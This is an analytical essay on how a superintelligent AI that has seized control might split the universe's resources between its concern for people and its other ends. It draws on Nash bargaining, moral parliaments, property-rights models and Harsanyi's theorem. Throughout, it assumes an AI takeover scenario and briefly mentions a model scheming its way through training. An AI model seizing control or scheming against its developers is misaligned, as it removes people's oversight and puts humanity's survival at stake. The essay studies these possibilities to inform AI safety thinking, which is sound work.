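Paperclips are the usual example of an end with linear returns. If an AI cares about their total number, the last galaxy is as useful to it as the first. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that if such an AI thought it had a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe, it would turn down any offer of less than half the universe. Many other ends could also have linear returns, including happy minds, computations and works of art.

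If Yudkowsky is right that at least one of the AI's ends will probably be open-ended, one is enough to receive most of the resources under a weighted sum. Suppose resources are again measured in stars, and the AI puts 0.98 of the weight on logarithmic ends, 0.01 on a logarithmic human term, and 0.01 on a single linear end. People get 1 star, the other logarithmic ends get 98 between them, and the linear end gets everything else. So even if linear ends are rare, the AI's use of distant galaxies may depend on whether it has one.

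He also thinks that limits are unlikely to arise by accident, because a utility function that covers the AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with extra parts that limit it in space, time and effort. This seems a good argument against expecting an AI that cares only about its own neighbourhood. It is a weaker argument against expecting diminishing returns, because a curve can be nearly as simple as a line. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes this point about 1 − e^(−0.01*x*). But neural networks are biased towards simplicity on various formal measures, and the paper concedes that it is hard to predict whether, on those measures, a risk-averse AI would be simpler than an ambitious one that schemed its way through training.

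Yudkowsky makes a related argument about satisficers, agents that accept any outcome above some standard. A satisficer's restraint might not last, since building an AI without that restraint could also meet its standard. An agent with diminishing returns, by contrast, still maximizes expected utility, and building a successor with linear values would lead to outcomes it likes less. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, agents with its recommended utility function avoid the standard traps in which inconsistent preferences lead to a sure loss, so they have no obvious reason to change on reflection. They would still want every bit of sunlight if nothing else competed for it. But once they had plenty, even a low-weighted term for humans could outweigh their other uses for some of it.

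Decision theory gives another reason to expect diminishing returns. If utility has no upper limit, there can be gambles with infinite expected utility, such as one that gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Some versions of the axioms behind expected utility rule this out by requiring utility to be bounded. An AI that revised its values to fit these axioms would eventually have diminishing returns, but the bound could be so high that its utility would be almost linear in resources across all the galaxies it could reach.

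Experiments on present systems give some indirect evidence, because the curve that determines how an expected utility maximizer divides resources also determines which gambles it takes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the two at 7.57 tokens, which is risk-averse. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues note that their method can't separate a dislike of risk from diminishing usefulness, but a model that maximizes the expected number of tokens shows little sign of either. It may only be doing the arithmetic it thinks the question calls for. Choices over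 so few tokens are also weak evidence about what a model would want if it had the resources of a galaxy.

Developers might be able to choose the curvature. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that character training could make models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those they were trained on. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports initial experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. It also conjectures that such training would shape an AI's ultimate ends, since a rational and well-informed AI with linear ends would not be risk-averse about resources. If that is right and the training holds at cosmic scale, it would rule out the linear rival value that leaves people with a hundredth of a star. It would also rule out valuing people linearly, which could have won them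 nearly everything.

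## Nash bargaining between values: where the proportional share comes from

A weighted sum gives people 1 per cent of the resources if both of the AI's values are logarithmic, and a bargain can give them the same share if both are linear. The standard theory of bargaining goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash considered two parties who could cooperate in more than one way, such as an employer and a union, and asked which way they would settle on. He assumed that both were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. Each had a utility function that covered gambles as well as certain outcomes and assigned zero to no cooperation.

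Nash did not model the offers and counter-offers. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and showed that only one rule meets them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the conditions in a modern form:

- Rescaling either party's utility function makes no difference to the agreement.
- No available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
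- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Nash bargaining selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is its improvement over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

Nash's proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities so that each party gains exactly 1 there. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave such an outcome a small probability and otherwise gave (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. So all the available outcomes fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge along the line where gains add up to 2. If every point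 in the square were available, the second and third conditions would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points eliminates only options the parties would not have chosen, so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is still the agreement.

His main example shows how this differs from maximizing a sum. Bill and Jack barter, and the product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. But the ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the sum would rise from 17 to 18 while the product fell to 56. The bargain gives the ball to Jack, who values it less, because he gains less from the rest of the trade.

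### From a product to a 1 per cent share

Nash's parties have equal power. One can make their power unequal by raising each party's gain to an exponent, called its bargaining weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do this for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is a party, and its exponent is the person's credence in it, or how probable they think it is that the theory is true. In the abstract of their working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as "bargaining among different internal parts of the agent".

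The exponents work like a head count. Suppose a hundred equally powerful negotiators divide the AI's resources, and one of them represents people while the other 99 represent the dominant term. If no deal means nothing for anyone, the product of their gains is *h* × (1 − *h*)⁹⁹. Its hundredth root, which is largest at the same point, is *h*^0.01 × (1 − *h*)^0.99. In general, a human term with bargaining weight *p* gets the share that maximizes

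*h*^*p* × (1 − *h*)^(1 − *p*)

As *h* grows, the first factor grows at the proportional rate *p*/*h* and the second shrinks at the rate (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*). The two rates are equal when *h* = *p*, so the product is largest there. With *p* = 0.01, the product is 0.932 if people get 0.1 per cent, 0.946 if they get 1 per cent, and 0.880 if they get 10 per cent. If people get nothing, the product is zero, however well the dominant term does.

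The choice of units doesn't affect the best division. Measuring human welfare from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies the product by 100^*p* for every division, so their ranking stays the same. For the same reason, the amount of welfare a star produces doesn't matter, and people don't have to pass the 99-to-1 test they face under a linear sum. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage, since moral theories may have no common scale. The drawback is that intensity has no effect either. If the AI came to care a hundred times as much about people while *p* stayed the same, people would get no more than before.

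Splitting the dominant term also leaves people's share unchanged. If the term consists of 198 unrelated ends, each with a bargaining weight of 0.005, every end gets half a per cent and people still get 1 per cent. With the same weights in a linear sum, people would have got everything.

The logarithm of the product is

*p* × ln(*h*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *h*)

which is the weighted sum of logarithms from the previous section, with *p* in place of *w*. The AI's values can be perfectly linear, because the bargaining rule supplies the curvature.

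If the values are curved as well, the bargaining rule adds its own curvature to theirs. If the human term is the square root of people's share and the dominant term is linear, people get about half of 1 per cent. The difference from a weighted sum is much larger when the human term is logarithmic in stars, where a weighted sum gave people a hundredth of a star. For the bargain, let the human term be the logarithm of one plus the number of stars, so that having none counts as zero. People then get about 5 × 10¹⁷ of the 2 × 10²¹ stars, or 0.025 per cent.

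### What happens without a deal

So far, failing to agree has left both sides with nothing. Suppose instead that without a deal people would get a share *d*ₕ and the dominant term would get *d*ₘ. If both values are linear, the bargain gives people

*h* = *d*ₕ + *p* × (1 − *d*ₕ − *d*ₘ)

They get what they would have had anyway, plus a fraction *p* of whatever a deal adds. The table uses *p* = 0.01 throughout.

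| Without a deal | *d*ₕ | *d*ₘ | People's share with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is paralysed and the resources go to waste | 0 | 0 | 1 per cent |
| The dominant term can secure nine-tenths by itself | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 per cent |
| The strongest value rules | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A lottery picks the ruler, with odds of 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 per cent |
| A fair coin picks the ruler | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 per cent |
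| The AI stands aside and people use everything | 1 | 0 | 100 per cent |

When an employer and a union bargain, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if they failed to agree, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that any such fact exists for moral theories inside one person, where the bargaining is only a metaphor. They want a theory of how morally uncertain people should choose, so they can adopt whichever disagreement point gives sensible advice. Someone predicting what an AI will do has to use what the AI actually does when its values conflict and nothing reconciles them.

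People do well in the first row because a paralyzed AI would take no action that went against the human term. But an AI that froze whenever two of its motives conflicted would perform badly on most tasks, so training would probably remove the habit. Paralysis also might not waste the resources, because if the AI hadn't yet taken control, people would still be free to settle the universe themselves, as in the last row.

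Rule by the strongest value seems a more natural default for a single mind. The sprinter in the earlier example just goes to the track, despite also wanting a game of chess. If the AI works like this, a deal could not give the strongest value anything it doesn't already have, so there is nothing to bargain over.

A random choice of ruler gives people 1 per cent only because the odds already contain that figure. The disagreement point that Kaczmarek and colleagues favour also assumes the share in advance. They model moral theories as traders in a market, each starting with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. Two theories trade only if both gain. When the stock of resources is fixed and both values are linear, no trade can help both, so people keep the 1 per cent they started with. A person can decide to grant such property rights to the theories they find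 plausible, but it is less clear what would create or enforce those rights inside an AI.

Deadlock among the AI's values could also make people suffer, which would be worse than getting nothing and would push the human term below zero. Once it fell by slightly more than 1 per cent of its full range, people would get no resources from the bargain. The dominant term's share is much more secure. People would get everything only if deadlock lowered the dominant term 99 times as much as having the whole universe would raise it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss such cases as examples of fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence dictates the choice. They find the Nash rule somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than a weighted average, though not immune.

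This matters for one candidate disagreement point, the "anti-utopia point", where every party gets its worst available outcome. A superintelligence could do dreadful things to people, so their worst available outcome is far below zero. With this disagreement point, people would get no resources even if nobody ever wanted those things to happen.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar problem for Abdullah, who runs a grants programme and is unsure whether animals matter. He can fund cash transfers, vegan leaflets, or the eradication of a disease that affects people and some animals. If he has equal credence in a theory that counts animals and one that doesn't, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome among these three, the Nash rule selects the disease project. Someone then applies for a grant to inject rats with random chemicals. This ranks below the disease project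 on both theories, but it makes the worst outcome much worse on the theory that counts animals. That weakens the theory's bargaining position, so the rule switches to cash transfers, which rank highest on the other theory.

The proposed remedy is to take the worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat project. For the AI, it would exclude pointless cruelty and bring the disagreement point back to (0, 0). This is a sensible fix for a theory of how one should choose, but an AI's actual conflicts might not follow it.

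### A sure share or a small chance of everything

Proposition 1 in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper covers the case where two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and every lottery over those options is also available. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst outcome, the Nash solution gives each theory the same expected utility as choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and taking the option it ranks higher.

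In the running example, the two options are giving everything to people and giving everything to the dominant term. A lottery with a 1 per cent chance of the first and a 99 per cent chance of the second has an expected value of 0.01 for the human term and 0.99 for the dominant term. If returns are linear, giving people a certain 1 per cent share yields the same values, so the rule ranks a sure 1 per cent of the universe equal to a 1 per cent chance of all of it. Nash noted that a fair bargain could be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

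Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a problem for the rule. They imagine James, who has a fixed charity budget and can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. One theory he takes seriously holds that money does enormously more good against poverty, and another holds the reverse. Many donors in this position want to split the money. Unlike a weighted sum, the Nash rule supports splitting even if returns are linear, with shares proportional to his credences. But the rule rates a suitably weighted lottery, which would send the whole budget to one cause, as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the lottery. They suspect that either returns aren't linear in such cases or splitting isn't better.

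This was one of the reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a weighted average in their working paper. In the version published in 2024, they leave open which approach is better.

A sum of logarithms does distinguish the share from the gamble. It averages the logarithms of the possible outcomes, whereas the Nash rule takes the logarithm of their average. Under the sum of logarithms, any chance of leaving people with nothing is therefore infinitely bad. The two rules agree about divisions without risk but not about lotteries, and the Nash rule's treatment of lotteries violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

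A sure 1 per cent would leave people rich, while the lottery would give them a 99 per cent chance of having nothing. A human term that reflected how people feel about their own lives would be curved, so its negotiator would insist on the sure share. But this caution weakens its negotiator's position if the lottery is also what happens without a deal. With a square-root human term, a sure share of 0.01 per cent is as good as a 1 per cent chance of everything. The dominant term's negotiator can therefore offer far less than 1 per cent, and people end up with only about 0.02 per cent.

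The lottery would be nearly harmless if the AI held a separate draw for each star, since people would win almost exactly 1 per cent of them. But Earth would be settled by a single draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether to settle such indivisible choices by chance. In their example, someone with 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of them finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. As an alternative, they suggest taking whichever option is most likely to win the draw. An AI that treated Earth this way would always give it to the dominant term.

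### Compromises and package deals

On a straight frontier, whatever one value gains, the other loses. A bargain does better for the weaker value when a good compromise exists. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories. Both the Nash rule and a weighted sum pick the compromise outright when each theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The two rules give different results when the weights are further apart. If the human term has a weight of 0.01, the weighted sum is highest at the dominant term's best option, and people get nothing. The Nash rule mixes that option with the compromise, using the compromise about 3.3 per cent of the time. The dominant term still gets 99 per cent of its maximum, as it did on the straight frontier, but people get about 2.3 per cent of theirs, more than twice what they got there.

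Combining decisions can make a new compromise possible. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to the homeless or to preventing human extinction. She is equally split between a moral theory that puts more weight on the donation and one that puts more weight on the killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash rule recommends tossing a coin both times. If they bargain over both together, Jenny follows each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight, so she lets the two die and funds work against extinction.

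The same trade could save Earth. Suppose keeping Earth accounts for half of the human term's range and distant stars for the other half, while Earth is a billionth of the resources that count toward the dominant term. Separate bargains would give people a 1 per cent chance of keeping Earth and 1 per cent of the stars. In a joint bargain, people keep Earth for certain and give up their claim to the stars, and both terms score higher. People get Earth and no stars whenever Earth makes up more than about 1 per cent of the human term's range.

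Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this sensitivity as a defect, which they call the "problem of small worlds". The only grouping of decisions that seems privileged is the one that includes everything, and nobody can work with that. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the right grouping is the set of plans an agent can decide on at that moment. No human can settle a complete plan for the rest of their life at once. A superintelligence might come much closer, so if its values bargained at all, they could probably bargain over Earth and the stars together.

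### Rules that give each side half

Nash's own solution weights all parties equally. It maximizes *h* × (1 − *h*), so on a straight frontier the human term gets half of the universe. In his paper, two people who can pay each other in money, and who value it linearly, end up with equal profits. The human term's share depends heavily on the number of parties. If 198 separate ends bargain with it as equals, its share falls from 50 per cent to about half of 1 per cent.

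Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution for two parties. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. The result is again half each on the straight frontier and the compromise at (0.7, 0.7) with the three options above.

The two solutions differ when one side can use less of the stock than the other. Suppose people can use at most half of it. The symmetric Nash solution still gives them half, because this limit rules out only splits the parties would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them a third, so that they and the dominant term each get two-thirds of the most they could use. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called monotonicity. Critics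 of the independence axiom argue that a party's best possible outcome affects what it can reasonably aspire to, even if nobody expects it to get that outcome.

### What would set the bargaining weight

Both symmetric solutions give people half, so bargaining alone doesn't explain a share of 1 per cent. That figure comes from *p*, which something about the AI would have to determine.

For a morally uncertain person, credences are an obvious candidate for the bargaining weights, because they have no arbitrary units and add up to 1. An AI that was 99 per cent sure that human welfare didn't matter could use its credences in the same way, but an AI that simply wants two different things has no credences to use as weights.

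The coefficient *w* in a weighted sum can't simply replace *p*, because *w* depends on units and *p* doesn't. If human welfare were scored from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, *w* would have to be a hundredth as large to express the same preferences. If *p* were equal to *w*, that change would cut people's share from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Someone would first have to choose a privileged scale, and bargaining was attractive partly because it avoided that choice.

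Bargaining weight could also come from patience. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the Nash solution is the limit of several models in which bargaining unfolds over time. In one well-known model, two parties take turns making offers, both lose from delay, and the party that loses more slowly gets the larger share. The human term would have a weight of 0.01 if it lost value from delay 99 times as fast as the dominant term did. The gap could easily be wider if the human term is about people now alive, who die within decades, while galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years. If a year's delay reduced the human term's value by 1 per cent and the dominant term's by a billionth, *p* would be about one in ten million, which still comes to about 2 × 10¹⁴ stars.

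## Moral parliaments and divided budgets

A bargaining weight of 0.01 is easier to picture as one seat in a parliament of a hundred. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed such a parliament for people who don't know which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain for each other's support on various issues and then vote, and the person follows the parliament's decisions. Someone who gave total utilitarianism a probability of 10 per cent and egoism 90 per cent might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who had worked on the idea with his colleague Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right.

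Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, filled in the details. Delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. In their main example, Kira chooses between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, so they want the linguine, and 10 care about all animals and want the curry. The last 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong and accept either of the other dishes. The 40 object only mildly to the other dishes, since Kira would enjoy them only a little less, while the other 60 strongly object to the pie. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on it, although few of them want it most.

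### One seat in a hundred

Suppose one delegate represents people, 99 represent the dominant term, and together they have to divide the AI's resources. If returns are linear and the delegates make no deals, people's share depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | How it works | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most votes wins | 0 |
| Range voting | Delegates score every option from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins | 0 |
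| Proportional chances | Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes | 1 per cent chance of everything |
| Divided budget | Each delegate spends a hundredth of the resources | 1 per cent |

Newberry and Ord point out that range voting without negotiation corresponds to maximizing a weighted sum. Giving everything to the dominant term scores 99 here, while giving 1 per cent to people scores 98.02.

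Under plurality voting, allowing trade could help the human delegate only if the majority is divided, because a united majority doesn't need the delegate's vote. If the dominant term's delegates split into factions of 50 and 49, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass, the larger faction can get the vote it needs from either the smaller faction or the human delegate, so the delegate's one vote is as useful to it as the smaller faction's 49.

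Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances because every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority gains by offering a small minority something in return for its votes. But the lottery will sometimes select an option that almost everyone opposes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt Bostrom's proposal, in which the delegates negotiate and vote as if chance will decide in proportion to support, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that they don't know how the decision is really made.

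The trick is risky for a party with one seat. If returns are linear, every delegate values a sure division of 1 to 99 as much as the lottery they expect. They might all vote for the division, which would give people 1 per cent, but they have no particular reason to. If they don't, people lose by 99 votes to 1. The trick may also be unavailable to a superintelligence that understands how it makes decisions. If the dominant term's delegates knew the lottery would never take place, they would have no reason to offer the human delegate anything.

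### Giving each value a budget

If each value has its own budget, there may be nothing to vote on. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, calls his version of this approach "internal bargaining". Each theory has an agent who gets a share of the person's money and time in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, as in the later market model of Kaczmarek and colleagues. In one of Plant's examples, a person has 60 per cent credence in a theory that prioritises preventing human extinction and 40 per cent in one that prioritises global poverty. If neither agent can offer the other anything useful, the person splits their donations 60 to 40.

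Similarly, if a human term had a hundredth of the AI's resources, they could be used for people without the dominant term's agreement. Caution would also put the human term at less of a disadvantage. When the alternative to a deal was a lottery, a human term with square-root returns got about 0.02 per cent of the resources. If it already has 1 per cent, it doesn't need to give up resources to avoid the lottery.

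Dividing a budget between two values can be wasteful when they favor opposite outcomes. Plant imagines one theory that favors saving lives and another that favors a smaller population. Their spending would largely cancel out, so if relieving poverty is nearly as good as the first choice under each theory, funding that together is better for both. He adds that the compromise might be worse for a theory with £1,000 if the opposing theory had only £1, because £1 could undo so little of its work.

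That seems right if the compromise has to cover the whole budget, but both theories would benefit from a smaller deal in which each moves £1 to relieving poverty. The richer theory would get slightly less from its own pound, but the other theory's pound would no longer cancel out a second one. So even a value with a tiny budget may have something to offer, if its spending would otherwise interfere with a value that has a larger budget.

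Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* treats moral theories as property owners that can trade and sign contracts, including contracts about later decisions. In one example, two theories with equal credence share 100 units of a resource now and will share another 100 later. The first batch can buy goods D or E, and the second can buy E or F. One theory values D at 10 per unit, E at 2 and F at 1, while the other values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If each theory spends its half of each batch on what it likes best, they buy 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which is worth 750 to each theory. If each instead agrees to give up its say over the batch that matters less to it, the first batch all goes to D and the second to F, and each theory gets 1,100.

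### Two choices at once

The payoffs in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of Jenny show that the same kind of trade is possible without property. Jenny divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a commonsense theory. Each cell below lists the outcome's value on the utilitarian theory first and its value on the commonsense theory second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
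| Fund work against extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian theory, the right donation adds 19 points and killing one person to save two adds 1. On the commonsense theory, refusing to kill adds 19 and giving to homeless people adds 1.

With separate bargains, Jenny tosses a coin for each choice. The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average value is zero on both theories. One time in four, she kills someone and gives the money to homeless people, an outcome worth −9 on both theories.

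A joint bargain leads to the compromise in the top right of the table, which is worth 9 on either theory. If gains are measured from −10, the worst value for either theory on the Pareto frontier, the product of the gains is 19 × 19 = 361 for the compromise and 10 × 10 = 100 for the two coin tosses.

The trade can also help a small minority. Suppose the commonsense theory had one seat in a hundred, and proportional chances really decided between the four combinations. Without a deal, Jenny would have a 1 per cent chance of refusing to kill. The commonsense delegate could offer to vote for the compromise instead of its own favourite, which would raise the utilitarian theory's expected score by 0.19. Each utilitarian delegate who switched to the compromise in return would lower that score by only 0.01, so up to 19 of them could switch without the utilitarian side losing by the deal. The compromise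 would then have up to 20 votes and a 20 per cent chance of winning. If the commonsense theory had more than five seats, its delegates could get everyone to vote for the compromise. But under Bostrom's trick, 20 votes would lose to 80, and the minority would gain nothing from the deal.

If the human term owned resources, it could trade some of them to have Earth spared. Suppose it owned 1 per cent of the reachable stars and had a 1 per cent chance of deciding what happened to Earth. If sparing Earth would use up a billionth of the AI's resources, the dominant term would lose about 2 trillion stars by agreeing to it. The human term would own 2 × 10¹⁹ stars, ten million times as many, so it could easily compensate the dominant term.

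But it might have to give up much more than that minimum. In the earlier example, where Earth accounted for half of the human term's range, people gave up all their stars for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues divide the gains from trade using Nash's original product, and with linear returns their rule would also make people give up all their stars. Ownership only guarantees that people do at least as well as they would have without trading.

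### How decisions are grouped

What Jenny should do depends on how she groups her choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A parliament has the same problem. Newberry and Ord warn that if it makes narrow decisions one at a time, it can choose a sequence that every theory ranks below some other available sequence. Considering everything at once is impractical, so they rely on common sense and would convene the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are reasonably clear.

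Lloyd's contracts partly solve the problem by letting theories trade across decisions made at different times. When future decisions are uncertain, theories can make an agreement that applies only if a certain kind of decision arises. One theory can even insure another against a choice that would go badly for it.

The order of decisions might matter a great deal to people under a superintelligence. The AI would probably have to decide what to do with Earth soon after taking control, but it would take billions of years to reach the most distant stars. If it decided about Earth separately, the human term would have one vote in a hundred and nothing to trade. The human term could trade distant stars for Earth only if the same negotiation covered both and the AI would still honour the agreement when it reached those stars.

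A parliament that compares options two at a time may be unable to settle even a single decision. Newberry and Ord give a version of a well-known voting paradox, with three equally probable theories. The first ranks the options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The parliament has no stable favourite, even though each theory's ranking is consistent.

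### When a small value has enormous stakes

Parliaments and divided budgets both limit fanaticism, which tends to arise when an improbable theory implies enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion for every living person. If a sentient insect mattered as much as a person, a one-in-a-billion credence in insect sentience would make insects outweigh humanity in her calculations. She ends up devoting almost all her time and money to insects.

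Plant objects that a small part of a person can "bully" the rest in this way. With internal bargaining, the theory that favours insects would get a budget in proportion to Heiyau's tiny credence in it, and exaggerating the stakes would not increase that budget. A theory's influence can still go to the choices that matter most under that theory. Plant considers someone with 40 per cent credence in a theory that condemns eating factory-farmed meat and 60 per cent in one that permits it. The person could order a salad now and do more charity work later as a concession to the permissive theory.

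Limiting fanaticism could help or hurt people. In the earlier weighted sum with a single linear end, that end and people each had 1 per cent of the weight, but the linear end took almost everything and people got one star. If each end had a budget proportional to its weight, people would get 2 × 10¹⁹ stars.

An AI that maximizes a linear sum of its values could spare Earth because an inhabited planet would add so much to the human term. But in a parliament with separate votes, that value would not affect the outcome, and the human delegate would need something to trade.

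Newberry and Ord accept that resisting fanaticism has drawbacks. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about facts must have one of three faults. It can be reckless, letting tiny chances of huge gains dominate; it can be timid, refusing small risks for arbitrarily large gains; or its preferences can be circular, like the parliament's preferences among A, B and C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain that fanaticism is a mistake.

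### Being unsure and wanting several things

All these models are about how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is true. An AI that wants several things may not be unsure about anything. It could know exactly how every plan would affect people and its other ends, and still have to choose a plan.

Voting and trading carry over from moral uncertainty to an AI with several values, because they require only that each party can rank the outcomes and has some power over the decision. Lloyd's case for property rights may suit such an AI even better than it suits moral uncertainty. He borrows it from economics, which studies people who want incompatible things when resources are scarce, without assuming that any of them is mistaken about what is valuable.

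Supporters of the weighted sum often argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, weighting each possibility by its probability and taking the average. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt this even for moral uncertainty, since different theories may not measure value on a common scale. The argument is weaker still for an AI that simply has several values, because it has no rival possibilities to average over. There may still be other reasons for it to maximize a sum.

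But the argument for giving every theory a seat is weaker for an AI too. Someone with 1 per cent credence in a moral theory thinks it might be true, which gives them a reason to take it into account if they want to do what is right. An AI's concern for people might only be one of its weaker wants, and it could recognize this want without thinking that it owed people 1 per cent of anything. Newberry and Ord can advise a person to imagine a parliament, but in an AI, something in its motivations would have to function as the seats and the voting rule.

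A change in the weights also means something different when they measure concern rather than credence. If a person loses most of their credence in a theory, Lloyd thinks the theory's old contracts should lose much of their force, because past beliefs shouldn't govern the person's present choices. This makes sense for someone who has learned that a theory is probably false. But suppose a bargain among an AI's values gave Earth to its human term in return for that term's claim to distant stars, and the AI's concern for people later faded without its having learned anything new. If the AI followed Lloyd's rule, people could lose Earth as well as the stars.

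## Whether a bargain survives inside one coherent agent

Parliaments, property rights and the Nash rule all treat an AI's values as separate parties. A superintelligence might instead have one consistent ranking of every plan it could carry out. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how such a ranking can depend on several others. He was writing about a society and its members, but the mathematics applies equally well to an agent and its values.

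The theorem has three premises:

- Each value ranks risky plans by their expected utility.
- The agent as a whole does the same.
- The agent respects unanimity. If every value ranks two plans as equal, so does the agent, and if every value ranks one plan above another, so does the agent.

It follows that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of its values' utilities, with no negative weights.

To see why in the running example, suppose both values are linear, and the agent assigns a utility of 0 to wasting all the resources, *u* to giving people everything, and *v* to giving the dominant term everything. As before, both values rank a sure division of 1 to 99 as equal to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of giving people everything and a 99 per cent chance of giving the dominant term everything. The agent must therefore rank them as equal too. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.01*u*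 + 0.99*v*, so the division has the same utility. By the same argument, giving people any other share *h* has a utility of *hu* + (1 − *h*)*v*. Neither *u* nor *v* can be negative, or the agent would sometimes choose total waste over an outcome that was better for both values.

The argument extends to outcomes that serve both values. A compromise might score 0.7 on each. An even chance of that compromise or total waste then has an expected score of 0.35 on each value. So does a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of giving people everything, a 35 per cent chance of giving the dominant term everything, and a 30 per cent chance of waste. Half the compromise's utility must therefore equal 0.35*u* + 0.35*v*, so its full utility is 0.7*u* + 0.7*v*.

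*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a weighted sum in another way, for a machine that acts on behalf of two parties. If the machine can choose between plans at random, the expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. By the earlier theorem about such sets, every plan on the Pareto frontier then maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' utilities. This covers every efficient bargain, including Nash's. But each bargain may need its own weights, whereas Harsanyi's agent uses the same weights for every choice.

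Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights or require any value to be linear in resources. An AI with two logarithmic values can satisfy all three premises and still give people 1 per cent. The theorem threatens people's share only if the values are linear over gambles, meaning that a sure 1 per cent of the universe is exactly as good as a 1 per cent chance of all of it.

### Preferring the share to the gamble

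Suppose an AI has two linear values but maximizes the expected value of the earlier sum of logarithms. It then strictly prefers the sure division to the lottery. The AI maximizes expected utility, but it violates unanimity because both of its values rank the two options equally.

The AI would even accept a loss for both values. Suppose it must choose between the lottery and a division that wastes 1 per cent of the stock and splits the rest 1 to 99. The division gives people 0.99 per cent of the stock and the dominant term 98.01 per cent. The lottery gives both more in expectation, 1 and 99 per cent, but the AI still picks the division.

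Whether the bargain conflicts with the AI's values depends on what makes those values linear. The AI's choices are consistent, and an observer could equally well describe it as having two logarithmic values that it fully respects. The bargain conflicts with the AI's values only if something inside the AI actually treats a sure share of the resources as equal to a gamble with the same expected share. If nothing does, the AI can be coherent and still divide its resources between the two values.

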